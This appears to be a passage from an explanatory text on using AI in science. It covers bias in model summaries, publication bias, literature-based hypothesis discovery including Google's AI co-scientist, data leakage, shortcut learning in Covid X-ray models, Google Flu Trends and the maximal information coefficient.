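Newer models mostly did worse. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but 40 against 20 is not very reassuring. All ten models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But the problem might persist, since *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpret unqualified claims, such as "exercise improves sleep", more broadly than scientists do.

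Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by about three quarters.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who had summarised the same medical articles for doctors. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high, which doesn't mean they drew one five times as often. If 30% of the experts' summaries were broad, for example, five times the odds would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries were. Some of the changes that make a conclusion broader are minor, such as turning "did not increase" into "does not increase".

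### Why a perfect summary can still mislead

A tool can summarise only published research, and researchers publish positive results more often than null ones. A team that finds no effect may never write up the study, and a journal may be less interested in it if the team does.

Suppose 20 teams each test a herbal tea against water as a remedy for trouble sleeping, and the tea has no effect. At the 0.05 threshold, each team has a 5% chance of a significant result, so the expected number of significant results is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

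Suppose one of 20 teams finds trouble sleeping in 23 of 100 tea drinkers and 36 of 100 water drinkers, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. It publishes, and the other 19 teams don't. A tool finds the one paper and correctly reports that trouble sleeping was 13 percentage points less common with tea. The average over all 20 studies would probably be within three points of zero. The published effect also has to look large, because with groups of this size a gap smaller than about 13 points isn't significant.

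Publishing some of the null results helps only partly. If a fifth of them were published, the tool would find about four null studies and one positive one, so 20% of the literature would be positive, compared with 5% if every study were published. Reading or citing the literature more accurately can't correct this, because the missing studies were never published.

Several papers may also describe the same people, as the myeloma studies did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against counting such papers as independent evidence and recommends marking findings that come from only one laboratory.

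### What papers leave out

Markus Strasser spent months building search tools for biomedical papers and trying to sell them to biotechnology companies. In *The Business of Extracting Knowledge from Academic Publications*, an essay apparently from 2021, he concluded that extracting statements from papers has negligible value in industry. He wrote that "close to nothing of what makes science actually work" appears as text on the web.

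Much of what a scientist needs is practical skill that nobody writes down. DuPont bought a patent for making rayon, couldn't get the process to work, and had to bring in the inventors. Researchers also withhold details on purpose. A chemist who makes a new molecule may describe the method as briefly as reviewers allow, to keep a head start on making the next one. Strasser added that figures and tables are worth at least as much as the text, but that programs couldn't interpret them. Strasser also said that experts already know their own field and whom to ask.

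PubMed, a biomedical index, gains over a million papers a year, more than anyone can keep up with. In *A Computational Inflection for Scientific Discovery*, Hope, Downey and colleagues therefore expected tools to help most when researchers explore beyond what they know. Their program Bridger, for example, led a researcher in human-centred AI to an author who applied graph theory to decision making.

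Strasser was probably wrong about demand, at least outside industry. By late October 2025, two months after its launch, Asta's public record of citations covered 113,000 queries. But Asta is free, so its use doesn't show that companies would pay for it. He was partly right about figures. Current agents can caption images, as in the catalysis archive, but OpenScholar and Asta still search blocks of text, so they can easily miss a result that appears only in a chart.

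His point about missing knowledge is his strongest, since a better model can't retrieve a step that was left out of the paper. That step matters to someone repeating a chemical synthesis, but less to someone checking whether 12 trials found the same effect, who mostly needs what the papers report.

### Checking a summary

It makes sense to start with the claims that a decision depends on, and to find the passage in the source that supports each one. If the passage only covers the same topic, the claim is still unsupported. Checking a few citations at random is less informative than it seems. If 20% of the citations are bad, a reader who checks ten still has about an 11% chance of finding nothing wrong.

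The next step is to compare the claim with the study's methods and results: who took part, what they received and for how long, what it was compared with, and how large the effect was. In the dulaglutide example, this would have revealed the missing 26 weeks. Checking whether two papers describe the same participants is also worthwhile.

Null results need a separate search, with terms such as "no effect" or "no significant difference". In medicine, trial registries list studies that researchers started but may never have published. An ordinary database search is useful too, because Elicit and the original reviewers each found studies the other missed.

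The user should look up each important paper on the journal's website and in a database of retractions. A tool may hold a copy saved before the paper was retracted, and its summary may still include a later paper that relies on the retracted one.

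## Proposing hypotheses by linking papers

Two papers can together imply something that neither states. Literature-based discovery uses this to propose new relationships by joining findings from separate sets of papers. The standard example is still the fish-oil hypothesis, which Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, proposed in 1986.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Raynaud's disease restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, a search for papers on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. Other papers, whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's, showed that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that patients' platelets tend to clump together, and that a fatty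 acid in fish oil reduces the clumping. No paper had connected the two sets of findings. Swanson, who worked through the titles by hand, connected them and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

He called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". Both halves were in print, but the people who studied Raynaud's and those who studied fish oil didn't know of each other's work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists other links he found the same way, including one between magnesium and migraine.

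The reasoning suggests a treatment without showing that it works. Aspirin lowers fever and people with pneumonia have fevers, but aspirin doesn't cure pneumonia. Thick blood could be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to help.

There are two ways to search for such links. An open search starts from one topic, such as Raynaud's, and collects everything linked to it, then everything linked to those things. Fish oil would be one of the many results. A closed search starts from two topics, such as Raynaud's and fish oil, and looks for what they have in common. Arrowsmith, a program Swanson developed with Neil Smalheiser, does a closed search by finding words that appear in the titles of both sets of papers. A closed search can only explain or support a hunch someone already has. Almost any two medical topics share a few terms, so a connection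 means little until someone has read the papers behind it.

There is little clinical evidence that fish oil helps Raynaud's. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on fish oil and Raynaud's. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's own. The fourth, a double-blind trial from 1989, supported the hypothesis; neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them knew who was taking fish oil. The fifth was a preliminary report from 1994 on people with mixed cryoglobulinemia, an illness in which Raynaud's is one of many symptoms. Fish oil had no significant effect on their Raynaud's.

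Wren calls the 1989 trial proof, which is too strong for a single trial that apparently nobody had repeated fifteen years later. The 1994 report doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because its patients had a different illness. Swanson's method produced a hypothesis that was worth testing and passed one trial, but one trial doesn't establish fish oil as a treatment.

### Forty thousand candidates

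Suppose a topic has links to 200 others, and each of those has links to 200 more. An open search then produces 200 × 200 = 40,000 chains, and as many candidate hypotheses unless some chains end at the same topic. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each of 40,000 hypotheses would need about 6,700 hours, more than three years of full-time work.

Wren built a network from 12.9 million records of medical papers, linking two terms if they appeared in the same title or abstract. It had 112,805 terms and 10.9 million links, an average of about 193 links per term. But the links are very unevenly distributed, and "blood" alone appeared in 17.5% of the records. Almost every topic is linked to at least one such popular term, and through it to most of the network. Finding candidate hypotheses is therefore easy, so a program's usefulness depends on how well it ranks them.

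The simplest ranking counts how many linking terms two topics share. This favours vague results, and Wren's lists had "blood", "females" and "males" near the top. Wren's alternative was to ask how much more often two terms appear together than chance would predict:

ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

If A and B each appear in 10% of abstracts, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 3%, the ratio of observed to expected is 3. For a chain from A through B to C, Wren took the smaller of the two ratios, since the weaker link limits the strength of the chain, then averaged these minimums over all chains between A and C. Suppose one chain has ratios of 12 and 5 and another, running through "blood", has 1.2 and 1.1. The average is (5 + 1.1)/2, or about 3.

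Wren tested this on 50 random terms by checking how early the strongest known associations appeared in the ranking. The new method scored 43% on average, and counting shared terms scored 9%. But the new method ranked Swanson's discoveries lower. Fish oil fell from 1,025th by counting to 1,512th on the list for Raynaud's, and magnesium fell from 166th to 458th on the list for migraine. A user who read only the first hundred results would have missed both discoveries with either method, although removing relationships that researchers already knew about would have moved both up. Two cases are too few to show which ranking is better, but a method that is good at recovering well-known associations may not be good at finding neglected ones.

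*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* repeated the Raynaud's search using only papers from before 1986. It found 1,852 linking terms, of which at most 8% were useful. With one of the two ranking rules, fish oil came 128th. It rose to 45th after a trained classifier and a filter on the type of term cut the linking terms to 47. However, these steps also cut the useful linking terms from 68 to 6, so they could have removed another discovery that depended on the discarded terms. It is also easier to design a good filter when you already know that fish oil should rank near the top.

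Another weakness of counting shared abstracts is that it ignores how two things are related. If fish oil made blood thicker, these programs would have proposed it just as readily. A user therefore has to read the papers on both sides of a link to find the direction of each effect. A language model can do some of that reading, which is an advantage over counting words, but using one also makes the system harder to test.

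### Predicting papers that already exist

Researchers usually test such a system by hiding all papers published after a certain date. The system ranks its proposed links using the earlier papers, and the researchers count how many of those links appear in the later ones. This gives them hundreds or thousands of cases to check instead of a handful of famous discoveries.

The test can score a system too high because popular topics get linked anyway. Suppose a new gene appears in 20 later abstracts, and "blood" appears in 17.5% of abstracts regardless of the subject. The chance that at least one of the 20 also mentions blood is 1 − 0.825²⁰, or about 98%. A program that predicted a link between every new gene and blood would almost always be right, but its predictions would be useless. The score is much more informative if the testers also report the score of a list ranked only by popularity.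 The test can also score a system too low, since it counts a good idea that nobody has tried yet as a mistake.

Hiding the later papers from a language model may not be enough, because the model may have been trained on them. Ke, George and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *BIODISCO* by using an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021. They tested their system on 134 biomedical hypotheses published in August 2023 and let it search only papers up to December 2022. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the typical similarity between the system's hypothesis and the published one was 0.68, compared with 0.34 for published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

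This comparison is too easy because the system received background on the right topic, and even restating that background would probably have scored above 0.34. "The drug raises blood pressure" and "the drug lowers blood pressure" are also similar by this kind of measure, although at most one can be true.

In their second test, Ke and colleagues did check the direction. They gave the system 300 pairs, such as a chemical and a gene, and asked whether each relationship was positive or negative. It was right for 90% of the chemical–gene pairs and 82–83% of the others, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because they had left out all the pairs with no relationship, the test shows that the system can often tell whether a real effect is positive or negative, but not whether it can recognize when there is no effect.

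Testing an old model prevents leakage but reveals little about how current models perform. *IdeaTaste* (2026) therefore tests both: four models released in 2026, which may have been trained on the papers they are supposed to predict, and two older models, which can't have been. If the newer models do much better, the cause could be better reasoning or memorization of the papers, so the older models give the safer estimate.

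### Google's AI co-scientist

Another way to prevent leakage is to ask a question whose answer nobody has published. Researchers at Imperial College London did this with Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language models that propose, debate, revise and rank hypotheses. Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they had access to it through a partnership with Google.

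The question was about phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most tails fit only one species or strain. Bacterial chromosomes contain small pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which use parts of phages to spread and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues had found one cf-PICI in seven species of bacteria. They asked the co-scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across species.

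He, Patkowski and colleagues already knew the answer. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (2025) reports that cf-PICIs make their own shells, which leave the cell with DNA inside but no tail. Outside the cell, the shells can pick up tails from phages that infect other species. To test this, the researchers mixed tailless shells from one species with tails from phages that infect another, then checked which bacteria received the DNA. The tail determined which species the particle could enter.

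The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails to reach more hosts. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that the system took two days and needed "only minimal background information" to produce this hypothesis, which "precisely matched" the laboratory's main discovery. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) specifies that the input was Costa's research question, introduction and list of references. The researchers had held back their results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have read them.

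The dispute is about how much of the answer was in the earlier papers. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, had reported that cf-PICIs make their own shells, need only tails from phages, and occur in many kinds of bacteria. A preprint had been public since September 2022, and the material given to the co-scientist included the published paper. The paper had also suggested that cf-PICIs are widespread either because they can enter an exceptionally broad range of hosts or because they are very old and have evolved separately in each group of bacteria.

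In 2023 the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could use only the tails of phages infecting the same cell. The missing step was the idea that the tails could come from elsewhere. The co-scientist may have got past the restriction because it had no reason to apply it, or because it failed to account for it. Penadés has said that all the pieces were already published and that the system put them together.

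That makes the case a good modern example of Swanson's method. According to one paper, cf-PICIs need only a tail, and according to others, the tail determines which species a phage can infect. Together, these findings suggest that different tails would let cf-PICIs into different species. Calling the input "minimal background" is misleading, because it contained most of this argument. But the hypothesis wasn't obvious, since the laboratory's members had the same papers and knew them far better.

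It is also unfair to compare two days with the years the laboratory spent, because much of the laboratory's work went into showing that the idea was true, and the co-scientist did no experiments. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) assesses the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some opened new lines of research in the laboratories. The system's developers and users wrote that assessment together, and the users knew which answer was right before they asked. A laboratory without the answer would have had five plausible ideas to test. One success also doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

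### What 6,749 scientists thought

A much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists to rate hypotheses about their own research. It started with 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. James Evans, who had predicted high-volume hypothesis generation in 2010, was a co-author. A language model extracted each paper's research question, background and hypotheses, and a filter removed background that revealed the hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses using only the question and the remaining background.

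Each scientist received five of these and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. In all, 6,749 scientists took part, fewer than six for every hundred preprints, and 5,259 of them gave usable answers, covering 25,139 ratings of hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found no differences between those who answered and those who didn't in anything they could measure, but as with Meng's election data, the groups could still differ in something unmeasured, such as their interest in AI.

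The models almost never predicted that an expected effect would be absent, as in "Melatonin does not help older people fall asleep faster." Human authors proposed a hypothesis of this kind in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Giving the models more of the paper, or letting them search the web, didn't close the gap.

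One likely cause is that models learn from a literature with few null results. The comparison may be a little unfair, because authors can have preliminary results that make "no effect" a sensible prediction, and the models had none. But these tools will rarely suggest "no effect" unprompted, so it makes sense to ask for it directly, along with the evidence that would support it.

The problem could make itself worse. Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers and found that the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, then rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. This doesn't show that AI caused the rise, because the researchers didn't know which authors had used AI.

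Models without a reasoning step tended to propose similar hypotheses, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that an idea is good. Reasoning models proposed hypotheses about as varied as those of the human authors. The scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work, and they gave more than twice as much weight to a hypothesis's probability of being true as to its novelty. They might therefore be reluctant to pursue a link between two distant fields, like Swanson's.

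The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings, and nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true. Bao and colleagues also used general-purpose models that generated hypotheses in a single attempt, so the results may not apply to systems that repeatedly revise their hypotheses, such as the co-scientist.

### Letting a model do the ranking

A language model asked to pick the best of thousands of candidate hypotheses may not choose the ones scientists would. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists. On every measure, the correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' was 0.35 or less, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Two of the models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors'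 own, by 7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Newer judges seem to do better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. *IdeaScientist* (2026) reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 between its three best judges and the average of two experts on 50 proposals, while the two experts had a correlation of 0.56 with each other. A third equally good expert would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.63 with that average, because averaging two people's scores reduces noise. The models were close to an extra expert but probably not quite as good.

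Better models probably explain part of the difference from Bao and colleagues' results, but the tasks also differed. Both newer studies mixed ideas from several systems, and if some systems were clearly worse than others, the bad ideas would have been easy to spot. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study judged ideas about a problem they had worked on themselves, and may have noticed faults that an outside expert would miss.

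Suppose a model picks the best 100 of 1,000 hypotheses, and the ratings follow a bell curve. Choosing at random would include about 10 of an expert's top 100. A model whose ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with the expert's would include about 24, and one with a correlation of 0.59 would include about 38. Either model would be useful for shortening a list, but even the better one would leave out most of the expert's top 100.

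## Extracting features from raw data

Testing any of these hypotheses statistically requires numbers, so a hospital's X-rays, heart recordings and doctors' notes must first be converted into a row of features for each patient. A person can write the rules for this conversion, or a neural network can learn them from examples.

### Rules that people write

A heart recording is a line with a tall spike at each beat. A program that finds 12 spikes in 10 seconds reports 72 beats a minute. Someone has to set the minimum height for a spike, and if it is too low, the program may also count the smaller wave after each beat and report 144.

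On a chest X-ray, dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest shows whether the heart is enlarged. But the heart looks bigger when the beam enters from the front, as it often does with patients too ill to stand, so this feature partly measures how ill the patient was. A program that counts mentions of tiredness in doctors' notes has to exclude phrases like "denies feeling tired". A feature taken from medical records might be the number of visits in the year before a diagnosis. If the counting period accidentally runs a week past the diagnosis, the feature includes visits that the diagnosis caused.

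These mistakes are easy to make, but anyone who reads the rule can find them.

### Features that a network learns

A neural network for images passes the pixels through many layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the arithmetic until the last layer gives the right labels. The second-to-last layer contains a list of numbers that summarises the picture, which researchers can use as features. For one of their models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used a network trained on ordinary photographs to turn each chest X-ray into 1,024 numbers, and a simple model then predicted Covid-19 from them. OpenScholar's numbers for each block of text are also learned features.

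Learned features can capture patterns that nobody thought to define, and often predict better for that reason. But nobody can say what feature 517 measures. It might respond to cloudy lungs or to a letter printed in the corner of the film, and it might change when the hospital buys a new scanner. If it contained the outcome, as the depression questionnaire did, there would be no list of questions to check. It also makes a poor hypothesis, because "Feature 517 is higher in people with pneumonia" can be tested only by someone with the same network, and a doctor learns almost nothing from it.

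### Choosing features before splitting the data

Extraction usually produces more features than a model needs, so the next step is to choose among them. A well-known textbook demonstration of how badly this can go uses 50 samples, 25 in each of two groups, and 5,000 features made of random numbers. Because the features are unrelated to the groups, any model should be wrong half the time.

The analyst picks the 100 features that correlate best with the group labels, then estimates the error by cross-validation. The analyst splits the samples into, for example, five sets of ten, trains the model on four sets, predicts the fifth, and repeats until each set has been predicted once. The model gives each sample the label of the training sample it most resembles. Over 50 simulations, the estimated error averaged 3%.

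About 250 of 5,000 random features would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance, so it is easy to find 100 that look predictive. Each of these 100 separates the two groups by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, and together they separate the groups almost completely. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem because the features were chosen using the held-out samples too. In a random set of ten samples, the chosen features had an average correlation of about 0.28 with the labels instead of about zero.

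The correct order is:

1. Split the samples into five sets.
2. Set one aside and choose the 100 best features using only the other 40 samples.
3. Train the model on those 40 samples.
4. Predict the labels of the ten samples set aside.
5. Repeat for the other four sets, choosing the features afresh each time, and combine the errors.

The average error is then about 50%. A single run could still give 40% by chance, since 50 samples give a standard error of at least 7 points. A filter that ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 features that vary most, can safely be applied before the split.

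People make this mistake with real data, often after a valid result has disappointed them. R4DS's *A Case Study* describes a researcher with 75 samples in each of two classes and about 10,000 predictors, who wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. The best valid result was just under 60%. After further attempts did worse, the researcher ranked all the predictors by a significance test and kept the top 300, all of which could have been noise, before cross-validating.

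### How much leakage matters

This mistake is a form of leakage, in which a model looks better than it is because its training or selection used information it would not have in real use. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured several forms by running a correct and a leaky version of the same analysis on up to 2,047 datasets. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In the sleep study, this score was 0.87.

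| Mistake | Average rise in the score |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the features using all the data | 0.005 at most |
| Choosing features on all the data, with more than one feature per ten samples | 0.018 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time | 0.023 |
| Picking the model with the best test score | 0.040 |
| Rerunning with ten random seeds and reporting the best | 0.045 |

A random seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, so the rise in the table's last row is pure luck, and it disappeared in datasets of 5,000 rows. The rises in the table are much smaller than the demonstration's 47 points, but the typical dataset had about 1,900 rows and only 18 features. The sleep study had 684 features for 7,929 people, or fewer than one feature per ten people, so screening the features on all the data would probably have done little harm. A tool that extracts thousands of features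 from 50 tissue samples is much closer to the textbook demonstration. A language-model agent can also try new seeds and models all night, which makes the last two rows of the table more worrying.

Leakage is common in published work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 affected papers. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its May 2024 update, and Roth still used that figure in 2026. The share of affected papers varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research. The count also depends on what reviewers treat as an error. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint included all 62 papers from a radiology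 review, while the running list includes 16 of them.

AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the count of about 650 papers with leakage is a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. The total is probably much higher, but reviewers may choose fields where they already suspect trouble, so their results don't show that most machine-learning papers have leakage.

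Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four political science papers that reported that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models were not substantively better in any of the four. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and another had used stand-ins for the outcome as predictors. Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so a tool that summarises papers will repeat such results as if they were sound. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leak in it.

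### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many American doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Its developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best fit 1,152 data points from the CDC. That is about 43,000 terms for each data point, compared with 100 in the textbook demonstration. Neighbouring weeks also have similar flu levels, so the data contained less information than 1,152 independent points would.

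Searches about high school basketball tracked the flu closely because the basketball season is in winter. The developers removed such terms by hand, but this catches only the terms that are obviously irrelevant. In 2009 swine flu spread outside the usual season and the program missed it completely, which suggests that it had partly learned to detect winter. Testing it on another ordinary winter wouldn't have revealed this, since winter searches and flu rise together in most years.

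Google updated the program in 2009, but it went wrong again in a different way. *The Parable of Google Flu* reports that in February 2013 it predicted more than double the CDC's figure for doctor visits. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A simple forecast from the CDC's older figures had an average error more than a third smaller than Google's. Combining those figures with Google's estimates more than halved Google's error, so the searches did contain useful information.

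The most likely cause of the later errors is that Google had changed its search engine. Google reported in 2011 that it had started suggesting related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". The number of flu searches then depended partly on what Google suggested, but the program still used it as a measure of illness. Outsiders couldn't confirm this explanation because Google never published the program's 45 search terms.

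### X-rays that gave away the hospital

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers built many models to detect the disease on chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt typical versions of these models using the same kind of data. Other researchers had collected the 408 positive X-rays from scientific papers and websites, while the 112,120 negative X-rays came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, including the style of lettering on the film, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

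The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained models on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases came from the same region, and tested them on the first collection. Performance fell sharply again. The Spanish negatives all came from one hospital, while the positives came from several, so a model could still learn to recognise the hospital.

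To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image, leaving the lungs unchanged. The model's odds of Covid-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size for comparison, none lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more.

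A marker like this is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. The models learned some real signs of Covid-19, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the performance. At least one such model reached several hospitals, according to the University of Washington, though DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

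### Generated values among the measurements

The features so far came from real recordings, even if a program misread them. A newer risk is that a model makes up some of the data. Öz warned in *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (August 2026) that generative AI could make a nonexistent disease mechanism look like a discovery. The warning is based on *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (January 2026), an opinion article by the computational biologist Thomas Burger. Burger goes through ten possible uses of generated data in omics, the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules. His article is an argument about risk and doesn't report a case where generated data led to a false discovery.

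Burger judges a use of a model by whether made-up output that nobody notices could lead to a false biological finding. Choosing which proteins to try in the laboratory passes this test, because a bad suggestion fails in the experiment. Replacing measurements with generated values is more dangerous. Burger told Öz that the usual problem is real data corrupted by "hallucination" somewhere in a long chain of processing, where an investigator would have trouble noticing it.

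Burger thinks generated comparison samples can be safe because invented details would make them more varied, which hides real effects instead of creating false ones. This holds only if the generated samples vary more than real ones. Suppose a researcher measures a protein in ten patients and ten healthy people. The group averages differ by half a standard deviation, giving a p-value of about 0.28. A model then learns from each group and generates data for 90 more people with that group's average and spread. With 100 people per group, the same difference has a p-value of about 0.0005, although nobody has measured anything new. If the protein had no link to the disease, this procedure would still give a significant result more than half the time.

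Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain the general problem with a ratio:

evidence = P(convincing if real) / P(convincing if not real)

One of their examples is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. Its image generator has learned what typical pictures look like, so it can produce a photorealistic image even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. Suppose the result looks convincing 90% of the time when the reconstruction is real and 2% of the time when it isn't. A convincing image is then strong evidence, because it is 45 times as likely when the reconstruction is real. But if the researcher tries 20 independent versions and shows the best, the chance of getting a convincing image when the reconstruction isn't real rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and the ratio falls from 45 to about 3. A sharper image wouldn't raise the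 ratio, because processing can't add information about the target that the original recording didn't contain.

The same applies to filling in missing values. *From descriptive to generative*, a review of methods for mapping gene activity across a tissue, recommends independent validation before treating filled-in values as discoveries. A dataset should have a column recording whether each value is measured or generated, so that users can rerun the analysis on the measured values alone. Users can also test the model by hiding some real measurements and checking how well it restores them. This test may overstate the model's accuracy if the values that are really missing differ from the hidden ones, for example because the instrument misses low concentrations.

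### Finding the errors

It is best to check the code first, because the program may have chosen its features before the split even if the report describes the data as "held-out". The split should come before any step that uses the labels, and it should keep all of one person's data together. DeGrave and colleagues kept each patient's X-rays together because some patients had several, and a model could otherwise score well by recognising people. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy and an absence of confusion between classes as signs of leakage, so a nearly perfect score is a reason to check the split again.

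Shuffling the labels is a good test of the whole procedure. The user reassigns the labels at random and reruns every step, including the choice of features. With two equal groups, the error should then average about 50%. In the textbook demonstration, the faulty procedure would still report about 3%, which would reveal the mistake. If the user shuffled the labels only after choosing the features, the error would rise to about 50% and the mistake would go unnoticed. The test also doesn't detect shortcuts, because shuffling breaks the link between the hospital's lettering and the diagnosis too.

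To detect shortcuts, the user can test the model at another site or in a later period. For Google Flu Trends, the later period was a year when flu arrived out of season. These tests can miss a shortcut that also works in the new setting. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can tell from an X-ray which way the beam was pointing, even at a new hospital. If doctors at both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients from the front, a model could pass the external test without learning anything about Covid-19. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports the team's advice that every hospital should supply both positive and negative cases, which at least stops a model from inferring the diagnosis from the hospital alone.

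If the user suspects a particular shortcut, the most direct test is to remove it, retrain the model and see how far the score falls. For the X-rays, this means covering the markers. The opposite test is to give a model only the suspected shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that apply this test to properties such as an image's sharpness. A detector should score about 0.50 if the property is unrelated to the diagnosis. In COVIDx, a widely available set of Covid-19 X-rays, the detectors could tell positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast. They found neither shortcut in three collections that medical professionals had compiled.

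## Fitting equations and models

Once a program has a table of features and has avoided leakage, it can look for relationships among the columns. Some methods return only a score for each pair of columns. Others return an equation, a description in words or a list of rules.

### Screening every pair of variables

The sleep study's 684 features make about 234,000 pairs, too many for anyone to plot. The usual measure, the Pearson correlation, works well for straight-line relationships but can miss other shapes. If people who sleep very little and people who sleep very long are both tired, the two halves of the curve cancel out and the correlation can be zero. Nobody knows the shapes in advance when a program screens every pair, so *A practical tool for maximal information coefficient analysis* argues for a measure that ranks relationships by strength, whatever their shape.

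David Reshef, Yakir Reshef and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2011, the maximal information coefficient (MIC). *MCC-SP*, a later genetics paper, sets out the calculation:

1. Plot the two variables and lay a grid over the points, for example three columns by two rows.
2. Calculate the mutual information, which is how much knowing a point's column reduces the uncertainty about its row.
3. Divide by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, so that every grid scores between 0 and 1.
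4. Try other grids, up to a size that depends on the number of points, and keep the highest score.

Suppose 25 of 100 people sleep very little, 50 sleep a normal amount and 25 sleep very long. Of the people who sleep very little or very long, 80% are tired, compared with 20% of those who sleep a normal amount. Half of the 100 people are tired, so the uncertainty about whether any one of them is tired is 1 bit. Within each group it is 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The smaller side of the grid has two rows, so the score is 0.28 divided by the base-2 logarithm of 2, which is 1, and it stays at 0.28. The correlation between sleep and tiredness would be about zero.

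Because MIC is the highest score from many grids, even unrelated variables usually score above zero. Simon and Tibshirani (2014), in *Comment on "Detecting Novel Associations In Large Data Sets"*, tested how well it can tell real relationships from noise by simulating eight kinds of relationship with increasing amounts of noise. MIC had less power than an older measure, distance correlation, for every shape except a rapidly oscillating wave. For a straight line it did worse than even the Pearson correlation. They concluded that MIC would produce too many false positives. Lower power doesn't change the number of false positives at a fixed threshold, but fewer real relationships pass, so a larger share of the results is false.

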